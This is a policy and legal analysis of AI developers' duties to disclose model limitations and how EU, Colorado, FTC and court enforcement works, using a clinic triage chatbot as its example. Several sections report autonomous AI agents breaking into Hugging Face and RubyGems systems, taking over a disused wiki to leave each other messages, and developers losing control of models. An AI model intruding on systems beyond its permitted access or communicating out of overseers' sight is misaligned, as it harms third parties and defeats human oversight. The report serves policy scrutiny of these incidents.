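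The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules negligently or on purpose, so it doesn't always have to prove what the developer knew. It does have to show a breach, and failing to test an ordinary model for heart attacks may not be one.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests for information to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reports that the office had written that week to more than 30 companies about copyright, and to some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor use after release. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026),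 which dates the Commission's public confirmation to 1 September, also counts more than 30 recipients, but this doesn't mean that the office questioned 30 companies about safety.

If a company ignores a request, the Commission must issue a second one before it can fine the company, according to Euractiv. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* reports that the office planned to keep informal talks as its main tool and use formal powers where those talks failed.

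The talks appear to have failed with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. These requests are the most forceful step the office is known to have taken.

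The office has few people for this work. In June it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit that would use the new powers has 36 people, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts, who can alert it to systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

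### Relying on developers to report their own failures

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, but European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that almost everything known about the incident came from OpenAI.

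Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. That seems to be wrong, or at least incomplete. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, written with Hannes Bastians, both report that OpenAI notified the AI Office. But even if that notice was prompt, officials depended on OpenAI to send it. If the company had not recognised its own models' work, or had kept quiet, officials would have known only what the victim knew.

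In two other incidents, outside researchers discovered what OpenAI's agents had done before OpenAI disclosed it. In one, the agents took over a disused German-language wiki and left each other about 18,000 posts over two months. In the other, they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission told Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI says that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious allegations.

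News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that a report had arrived, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The spokesperson's confirmation is the better evidence, but he declined to give the date of the report, which matters because reports are due "without undue delay".

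The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web notes that neither deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly to include events that could have caused harm. Aviation regulators have likewise long collected reports of near misses, because a failure that hurt nobody may hurt someone if it happens again.

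Another obstacle is the Act's research exemption, which excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has described the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach as an unreleased research model, and lawyers quoted by Constantin contend that the Act does not cover such testing. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that similar ones in future may not be. A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, which helps the Commission's case. The exemption would not be an issue for the clinic chatbot, because patients were already using it.

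Developers are under some pressure to report more. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI announced one in September 2026, after the outside researchers published their findings.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office has opened three channels that don't depend on the developer, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains:

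- Anyone can complain about AI systems that the office supervises.
- Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about the model's developer.
- People who work with AI developers can report breaches in confidence.

The clinic's patient could not take her complaint to the office, which supervises a chatbot only if the same company made both the chatbot and the model, or the chatbot is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The clinic chain built its chatbot on another company's model, so her complaint would go to a national authority. National authorities are less prepared than the office. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to 高's article, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

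The clinic chain could use the second channel. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that such a complaint can allege a breach of Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to give customers a good understanding of a model's limitations. The chain would have useful evidence, such as its records of the missed heart attack and the documentation it received. But it would also have a reason to stay silent, because the complaint would describe its own failure to test the chatbot.

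The third channel could provide evidence that neither the patient nor the chain has. For example, a tester at the developer could report that colleagues had recorded missed heart attacks but left them out of the documentation. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, confidentiality was the main safeguard when the office launched the tool, because the EU's whistleblower directive did not yet cover breaches of the AI Act. The directive also bans retaliation, which matters when the employer can easily guess who spoke because only three people had access to the test results.

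### Colorado's attorney general

Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules in Colorado's 2026 act, and the legislature wrote twice into the act that it creates no new right to sue. An employer that receives an incomplete list of a hiring tool's limitations can complain to the attorney general or sue under its contract, but it cannot sue under the act.

If Colorado's attorney general thinks a developer can fix a violation, the attorney general must send a notice and wait 60 days before taking action. A developer that fixes the problem in that time faces no action. The attorney general does not have to give this notice if the office can show that the developer broke the act knowingly or repeatedly, and the notice requirement ends on 1 January 2030. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, and courts can impose a penalty of up to $20,000 for each one.

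Suppose a company knew that its hiring software marked down applicants with long career breaks and did not list this as a limitation. After receiving a notice, it could send every employer a corrected document and pay nothing. Employers would get the information within two months, much sooner than through a lawsuit. But applicants the software had already rejected would get nothing from the cure, and a developer could reasonably decide to wait for a notice before disclosing anything awkward.

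The exception for knowing violations reduces that temptation, but it is hard to use. The attorney general would have to show that the company knew of the weakness and probably also that it knew its documentation left the weakness out. Legislators gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general can assign other staff, but a post that size leaves little time to read developers' test records. From January 2028 the office must publish how many cases it has brought and how many developers failed to cure violations, so outsiders will be able to see whether it is enforcing the act.

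### Deception law

A developer can also get into trouble for what it chooses to say. The FTC Act and similar state laws prohibit deceptive business practices, and they apply to AI companies without mentioning AI. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if:

- it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably;
- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it.

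The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Vague praise, such as calling a product "amazing", is usually too empty to mislead anyone, but a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim *before* making it. A developer that never tested its hiring tool has no known limitations to disclose under Colorado's act, but it violates the FTC's reasonable-basis requirement if it advertises the tool as 95% accurate.

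The FTC has brought several such cases against AI companies. Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that the detector was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, and that Workado had trained it to classify only academic writing effectively. Evolv sold AI security scanners to schools with claims that the FTC called unsupported. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv's 2024 settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. DoNotPay, which promoted a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer.

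A Texas case is closer to the clinic's. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied this, but in a 2024 settlement it agreed to tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knew of or could reasonably know of. This duty binds only Pieces, but Texas obtained it without an AI statute, and it is broader than the duty Colorado's legislators kept in theirs.

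The FTC's remedies are limited. It generally can't collect civil penalties for a first deception, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting refunds for consumers. Its priorities also change with its leadership. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce fake customer reviews, but in December 2025 it cancelled the order and concluded that its complaint had not shown a violation. The case concerned a harmful use rather than a false claim, and it suggests that deception law is a weak tool for making developers refuse harmful uses.

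States are now using deception law against the largest developers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses these eight suits. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, but each case will proceed in its own state's courts.

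Their main charge is that OpenAI presented its products as safe, particularly to parents, without any basis. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and conversations in which ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide. They also point to OpenAI's age ratings, its non-profit origins and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they describe as parts of a façade. To show that OpenAI should have known of the dangers, they cite whistleblowers and other internal critics, who said the company hurried from one release to the next with too little testing.

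OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims, and some look stronger than others. An age rating is a fairly specific statement to parents about who can use an app. "Trustworthy and reliable", another phrase the states attack, is closer to ordinary praise, and OpenAI can point to its notices that ChatGPT makes mistakes, although a small notice does not usually excuse a misleading headline. The broken pledge is harder for the states to use, because breaking a promise is generally deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it or kept advertising it afterwards.

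State laws also differ on what a company must have known, so the same evidence could be enough to win a case in one state but not in another. Kansas prohibits many false claims only if the seller knew or had reason to know they were false. In Florida, a court can order penalties if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

Deception law does little about a developer that says nothing. The developer in the clinic case never claimed that its model was safe for triage. An attorney general would have no obvious statement to challenge unless its sales staff had made more favorable claims to the clinic chain, or it had advertised good results on medical tests while hiding the missed heart attacks.

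### Finding the evidence

In the clinic case, the best evidence would be a dated test result showing that the model had told people with jaw pain and nausea to rest. The parties could still dispute who read the result. Internal messages can show who did, for instance if a product manager asked whether to delay the launch. A log of customer complaints would show whether the developer learned of the problem after release, when it could still have warned the clinic chain.

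According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency*, the law generally treats a company as knowing what an employee knows if the fact is material to that employee's duties. A tester's job is to find failures, so the company would probably be treated as knowing about a failure that a tester reported, even if nobody read the report. This partly resolves the uncertainty over the word "known" in Colorado's act. However, courts are more reluctant to combine facts known to different employees when a law requires deliberate wrongdoing.

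Attorneys general and the FTC can demand documents before they sue. Private plaintiffs normally have to sue first and then get documents through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In November 2025, for example, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to newspapers suing it for copyright infringement. Developers can withhold confidential communications with their lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a company can't hide an ordinary safety test by copying its legal department on the results.

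Discovery also depends on the defendant searching honestly. In the *Benavides* case, Tesla said it could not find the data the car recorded in the crash, and an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. The clinic's patient would have no such object to examine because, unless she kept a screenshot, her conversation exists only in the records of the clinic chain and perhaps the developer.

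Record-keeping laws are meant to prevent such gaps, but they may not require the most useful records. Colorado developers must keep, for at least three years, the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied. The Colorado General Assembly listed version numbers, change logs, documentation and notices to deployers, which show what a developer disclosed but not what it knew. Developers would also have to keep test results if a court or the attorney general decided that they could not demonstrate full disclosure of known limitations without them.

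In the EU, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation for ten years but may delete automatic logs after six months, unless another law requires them to keep the logs longer. Under the new product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue. A patient who learns after a year that software assessed her symptoms could find that the provider has already deleted the log of the conversation.

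If the developer never tested for the danger, there may be no document to find, and the patient has to prove what a careful developer would have discovered. Her expert could run 300 conversations about heart attacks without chest pain and count the failures. But the expert needs the version of the model she used, and developers often retire old versions within a year or two. Colorado's act requires a developer to keep the version number, but the number is of little use without the model. A lawyer who suspects a fault in a model should ask the developer at once to preserve that version and its settings. Archiving retired models would cost little compared with training them, and a rule requiring it would let courts test claims about foreseeability instead of relying on rival experts' opinions.

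### Does candour increase a developer's liability?

Publishing a frank safety report carries some legal risk for a developer, because courts can admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. The eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face in their complaints, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A published weakness also shows that the company knew of the danger by that date, so a later failure to act looks worse and may lead to punitive damages.

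Withholding a known limitation is usually riskier for a developer than publishing it. If a developer has found that its model misses 2% of certain heart attacks, discovery in a lawsuit will probably expose that result anyway. Publishing it makes a lawsuit easier to start but adds little to what a determined plaintiff could eventually prove, while withholding it makes the company look as if it hid the problem. A report that reaches customers can also serve as the warning that product liability law requires, and it gives the company a factual basis for its advertising. Publishing only the good medical results is risky, because it may mislead readers even if every figure is true.

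The legal incentive to avoid knowledge therefore applies mostly before a developer runs a test. Once the developer has the result, it is generally safer to tell customers and fix the problem than to record the result and do nothing, and the worst position is to publish a weakness and then ignore it.

Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of being open about safety problems. Federal courts already exclude evidence of later safety improvements when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. Similarly, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That doesn't by itself stop an injured person from relying on the facts in the report.

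American hospitals have stronger protection. Under a 2005 federal law, they can send analyses of medical errors to specialised safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain them, though the patients' original medical records remain available. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's discussion of why a model failed while leaving the test results and conversation logs open to courts. If it protected the results too, the clinic's patient would lose her best evidence, and a developer could keep evidence of a known danger out of court by reporting it to a safety organisation.

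### Speed, expertise and remedies

| Enforcer | Who can start a case | Expertise and access | Speed so far | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The office; others can only complain or send alerts | Specialists, with power to inspect models | First requests three weeks after its powers began | Information, changes, withdrawal, fines |
| State attorney general | The attorney general | General lawyers; can demand documents and hire experts | In Colorado, often a 60-day wait before suing | Court orders, penalties, sometimes refunds |
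| FTC | The agency | Experienced with advertising claims; can demand documents | About two years from the school stabbing to Evolv's settlement | Orders on future conduct; limited money |
| Injured person | Anyone with a legal claim and a lawyer willing to take it | Hired experts; documents mostly after filing | Six years from the *Benavides* crash to the verdict | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages |

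The AI Office's quick start may not lead to quick penalties. Christoph compares it with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, within months of those rules taking effect, but didn't fine X until December 2025, two years later. The office can still protect people sooner than a court can if its request for documents leads a developer to fix a fault.

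An injured person has the strongest reason to sue, but she learns of the problem last and starts with the least information. An attorney general can act before anyone is hurt and does not have to prove that a better warning would have saved a particular patient. But most states elect their attorneys general, who choose cases that voters will understand. Nine states have sued over ChatGPT, which over a billion people could recognise, and much of their case concerns children. A triage chatbot at a regional clinic chain is an unlikely target, even if it is more dangerous to its users.

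Public enforcers could help private claimants by sharing what they find, but the AI Office must protect confidential business information and also treats complaints as confidential. The office might therefore hold the test that would prove the patient's case while she and her lawyers did not know it existed.

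## What limits do free speech, trade secrets and federal law place on these duties?

The confidentiality rules that bind the EU's AI Office are one limit on disclosure. In the United States, developers can also challenge a disclosure law itself by arguing that it violates their freedom of speech, takes their trade secrets or conflicts with federal law.

### Facts and opinions

The First Amendment generally stops the government from forcing people or companies to speak, but it allows some required disclosures, such as ingredient lists on food and warnings on drugs. The leading case on such rules is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business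 to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells if the rule is reasonably related to a proper aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court limited that rule. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The court held 5–4 that the centres would probably win. It reasoned that the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and that abortion is a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centres to announce that they were unlicensed, in as many as 13 languages. The court found this too burdensome because California had shown only a hypothetical problem. But it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings,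 or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

When *Zauderer* does not apply, the state has to pass a harder test. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media platforms to report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about them. The federal appeals court that covers California held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on contested subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce it.

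Weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had rejected a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful material. The assessments would have gone to the state in confidence, so a legislature can't avoid the free-speech problem just by keeping the reports private. But the court suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be lawful.

A duty to state measured error rates fits these rulings well. "The model missed 6 of 300 test cases of heart attack without chest pain" is a fact about the developer's own product that anyone with access to the model and the test can check. Whether the model erodes public trust or deepens inequality is a judgment on which people often disagree for political reasons.

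Some health warnings are controversial too. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the same appeals court blocked a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most agencies that had studied it disagreed with the one that called it a probable carcinogen. An AI developer could raise a similar objection to a compulsory warning that its chatbot causes psychosis. Its objection would be much weaker if the state instead made it report how often the chatbot agreed with a deluded user in a specified test. It could still object to the burden of reporting error rates for every conceivable use, so a law limited to the uses a developer markets is safer.

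### California's training-data law

Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has challenged three states' AI laws in court. Its first suit is against California's AB 2013. Since January 2026, that law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that the summary must cover at least twelve topics.

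xAI sued in December 2025. It argues that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets, and it has also brought a due-process claim. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, the company says that its choice of datasets gives it a competitive advantage. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, he wrote in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), which made it hard to find that the company would probably win.

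xAI appealed, and the appeal appears to be still undecided. California calls the required summary "classic commercial speech" that helps people choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, supports California on this point. It argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

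The summary is factual, which favours California. xAI's better argument is probably that few people choose a chatbot by reading about its datasets, so the law helps consumers less than disclosing error rates would. If xAI won on that ground, a duty to report error rates would survive, but a ruling that a developer's technical documentation is not commercial speech would threaten almost every disclosure statute.

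### Colorado's paused act

On 9 April 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the state's 2024 AI act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists its main arguments:

- The act compels speech, favours some viewpoints over others and burdens users' speech.
- It regulates companies outside Colorado and burdens trade between states.
- Key terms are too vague.
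- It denies people equal protection of the laws.

xAI's lawsuit mainly challenged the developer's duty to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", rather than the duty to list limitations. Colorado's act excluded measures to increase diversity or redress past discrimination from its definition of discrimination. xAI argued that the state was using the act to build its own views into AI systems. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, objecting that companies would have to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes while some deliberate discrimination remained legal.

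That exemption gave xAI its best argument, since a state that permits discrimination for one purpose and forbids it for others seems to favor one viewpoint. Colorado's best answer is that refusing someone a job is conduct, which states have long regulated, even if software recommended the refusal.

No judge has decided who is right. The order of 27 April, sometimes mistaken for a restraining order, records a pause that both sides wanted. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the text, in which Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act or opening an investigation. The ban covers any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which the company has yet to file. It also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and Colorado enacted one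 in May.

xAI has to file within 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing" the old act or its replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) counts the 28 days from the new legislation and arrives at 11 June. The order's wording seems to count from the attorney general's final rules instead, and the docket showed no such request by mid-November.

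The new act requires the attorney general to adopt certain rules by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. If he adopted them that day, xAI could wait until 29 January to file, and the court would then need time to decide. The order does not limit the pause to xAI. So if a company hid a known flaw in its hiring software in January, it would apparently be safe from action by the attorney general, who alone can enforce the disclosure rules. An employer that wants the information in the meantime could require it by contract.

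The repeal also removed much of what xAI had challenged. The new act has no separate duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws. Its requirement to list known limitations is close to the kind of factual disclosure that *Zauderer* allows. A challenge to the duty to describe "known harmful or inappropriate uses" would be somewhat stronger, because a company has to form an opinion about what is inappropriate.

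### Free speech and use restrictions

A law that forbids a use raises the different question of whether it suppresses speech. xAI's third suit challenges Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the making of realistic sexual images of real people. A federal judge has twice refused to block the ban, most recently in September 2026. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), quotes the judge as saying that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. The judge also relied on xAI's delay in suing, which would not help Minnesota at trial. The company sued almost three months after the ban passed and days before it took effect.

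In October 2024, by contrast, another federal judge blocked most of a California law that targeted deceptive election deepfakes but also covered parody and political criticism. A restriction is therefore safer from a free speech challenge if it covers a narrow and plainly harmful use. A rule against clinics letting a chatbot triage patients without a nurse should be safer still, because it mainly governs how clinics provide care.

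### Are test results trade secrets?

American law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't have it. A model's weights and training methods can easily qualify. Test results sometimes can too, since a rival that learns which methods failed can avoid paying to try them.

The closest precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a pesticide maker objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose the company's health and safety tests. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it publishes secrets it had promised to keep. But Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after Congress had made clear that the agency could disclose them. The court also said that if the data revealed a pesticide's harmful side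 effects and customers stopped buying it, the lost sales would not amount to the taking of a trade secret.

That distinction suits AI. A developer could not claim compensation merely because clinics bought another model after reading that its own missed heart attacks. It would have a better claim if the state published its training methods. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public. Rivals gain much less from a list of a product's failures than from a recipe they can copy.

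Colorado's act requires developers to give deployers their documents in a form that protects trade secrets. "If information is withheld," the Colorado General Assembly wrote, "the developer shall notify the deployer." Because that sentence comes at the end of the item on information deployers need for their own notices to consumers, a developer could argue that it does not apply to the list of known limitations.

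Even on the broader reading, the developer doesn't have to explain what it left out or why. A supplier of hiring software could say it had withheld some information to protect trade secrets, and the employer would have to guess whether that meant source code or a bias against older applicants. American litigants who withhold privileged documents usually have to describe each one. A similar rule for developers would let the employer press for an answer or buy from someone else.

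### Weaknesses that attackers could use

Reporting that a chatbot misses certain heart attacks gives nobody a way to harm a patient, but if a report includes the exact wording that gets past a model's safety filter, readers can copy it.

Research on ordinary software supports both sides of this argument. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that publishing a security flaw made the vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham found that full publication made attacks start earlier and spread to more targets, although it did not increase their total number.

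AI developers may gain less from publishing weaknesses than software companies do, because retraining does not always remove a weakness and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. But attackers can find weaknesses by experimenting, so a developer that stays silent may leave only its customers uninformed.

The usual compromise is to tell the people who can act on the information and publish the details only after a fix. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, takes a version of this approach. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers could remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from public reports, but the largest would have to show independent evaluators the unedited material. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* (2026) adds that the public could not use freedom-of-information requests to obtain assessment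 reports given to the regulator.

A confidential report to a regulator may never reach the clinics that need it, and a message to a hundred thousand customers will not stay secret for long. It makes more sense to tell customers the failure rate but not the method of attack. They need to know that users can often talk a clinic's chatbot out of referring them to a nurse, but they don't need a script for doing it. A regulator with the full report can check that the developer has withheld only the script.

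### Federal pressure on the states

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is called preemption. The president can't override state laws by executive order alone. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, instead sets up a process for discouraging and challenging state AI laws. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, and states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous could lose some broadband funding under the order. The department has intervened in a lawsuit seeking to invalidate Colorado's AI law. This appears to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

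The FTC has objected to both Colorado acts. In July 2026, it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), the FTC argues that the new act's liability rules pressure developers to alter their models' outputs, that some of these changes could deceive customers, and that the federal ban on deceptive practices may therefore override the act.

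The objection raises a real concern, because a developer that feared discrimination claims might quietly make its predictions less accurate while still advertising them as the best available. But the developer could avoid deceiving customers by telling them about the change. The objection also has little to do with the duty to list known limitations, which gives customers more accurate information. A policy statement does not bind the courts, and states have enforced their own deception laws alongside the FTC's for decades.

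### The bills before Congress

Only Congress could remove the state laws quickly, and its members have considered several ways to do it. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft in March 2026, described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated the Great American AI Act, which would limit state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its reported terms.

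Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. The company called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Proposal | State duties it would displace | State powers it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Some AI laws | Some consumer protection |
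| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws on AI development, for three years, including the California and New York frontier laws | Not all state AI laws are covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, state purchasing |
| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | State AI laws, but no text is public | Unknown |
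| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Some laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Child-safety and civil-rights laws |

Congress has enacted none of these proposals. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still weighing a national standard in late November 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse.

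Supporters of a single national law have a good argument that, because developers sell the same models in every state, the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. Small companies also find it harder than Google does to follow dozens of different laws. A federal agency can hire specialists and see classified intelligence about biological or cyber threats, which a state attorney general generally can't.

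The states' best reply is that Congress keeps proposing to replace state laws but has not passed anything to put in their place. States also learn from each other's mistakes, and Colorado rewrote its own act before the act took effect. A federal "floor" (a minimum that states may exceed) would give customers in every state some protection without stopping state experiments, but it would not give companies a single set of rules.

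The FRONTIER Act is a reasonable compromise on preemption. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supported it after its sponsors narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks that the bill regulates, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Colorado's duty to list a hiring tool's limitations would probably survive because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, that duty's survival could depend on whether a document sent only to customers counts as "public disclosure". Most criticism of that draft was about other issues, such as Hashim's (2026) main objection, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, that it would make dangerous models harder to block.

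### Which duties are most secure?

The ordinary duty to warn of a product's dangers looks safest from legal challenge, at least for harms that don't come from the ideas in a chatbot's speech. It is part of general injury law, which the FRONTIER Act would expressly preserve. A duty to give customers measured error rates for the uses a developer markets also looks safe. It fits *Zauderer*, reveals little that a rival could copy and has not been the main target of federal objections. Colorado's requirement to list known limitations shares most of these strengths, although the attorney general can't enforce it yet.

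California's and New York's frontier laws are more vulnerable, because companies' assessments of catastrophic risk involve more judgment than an error rate does, and because several federal proposals would displace the laws' central duties. A duty to publish opinions on controversial social harms would be the most vulnerable, because courts have already ruled against similar laws for social media.

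The clinic's patient would lose little if Congress overrode the frontier laws, since neither requires a developer to disclose missed heart attacks. The unpublished Senate text would do her far more harm if it also limited state injury claims.

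## How can a duty cover harms that nobody foresaw?

Colorado's requirement that developers list known limitations would probably survive a free-speech challenge, but a developer can keep its list short by testing less. A rule that covers unforeseen harms has to remove that incentive.

### What it costs to look

Suppose a developer can pay $1 million for a thorough safety test of its model. The test has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw, and a flaw the developer knows about costs $10 million to disclose and fix. On average, testing costs

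$1 million + 0.3 × $10 million = $4 million.

If the developer is liable only for flaws it knows about, it pays nothing when it skips the test, saving $4 million on average. The flaw is just as likely to exist, but other people bear the cost.

Now suppose an undiscovered flaw would do $20 million of harm, and the developer has to pay for that harm whether or not it knew of the flaw. Skipping the test then costs the developer 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, on average, so testing is cheaper. It stays cheaper as long as the flaw would do more than about $13.3 million of harm.

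This result depends on injured people being compensated. If they recover only half of their losses, skipping the test costs $3 million, and the developer again saves money by not testing. With these figures, it will test only if it expects to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm. Many people never learn that software contributed to their injury, so a developer could easily expect to pay for less.

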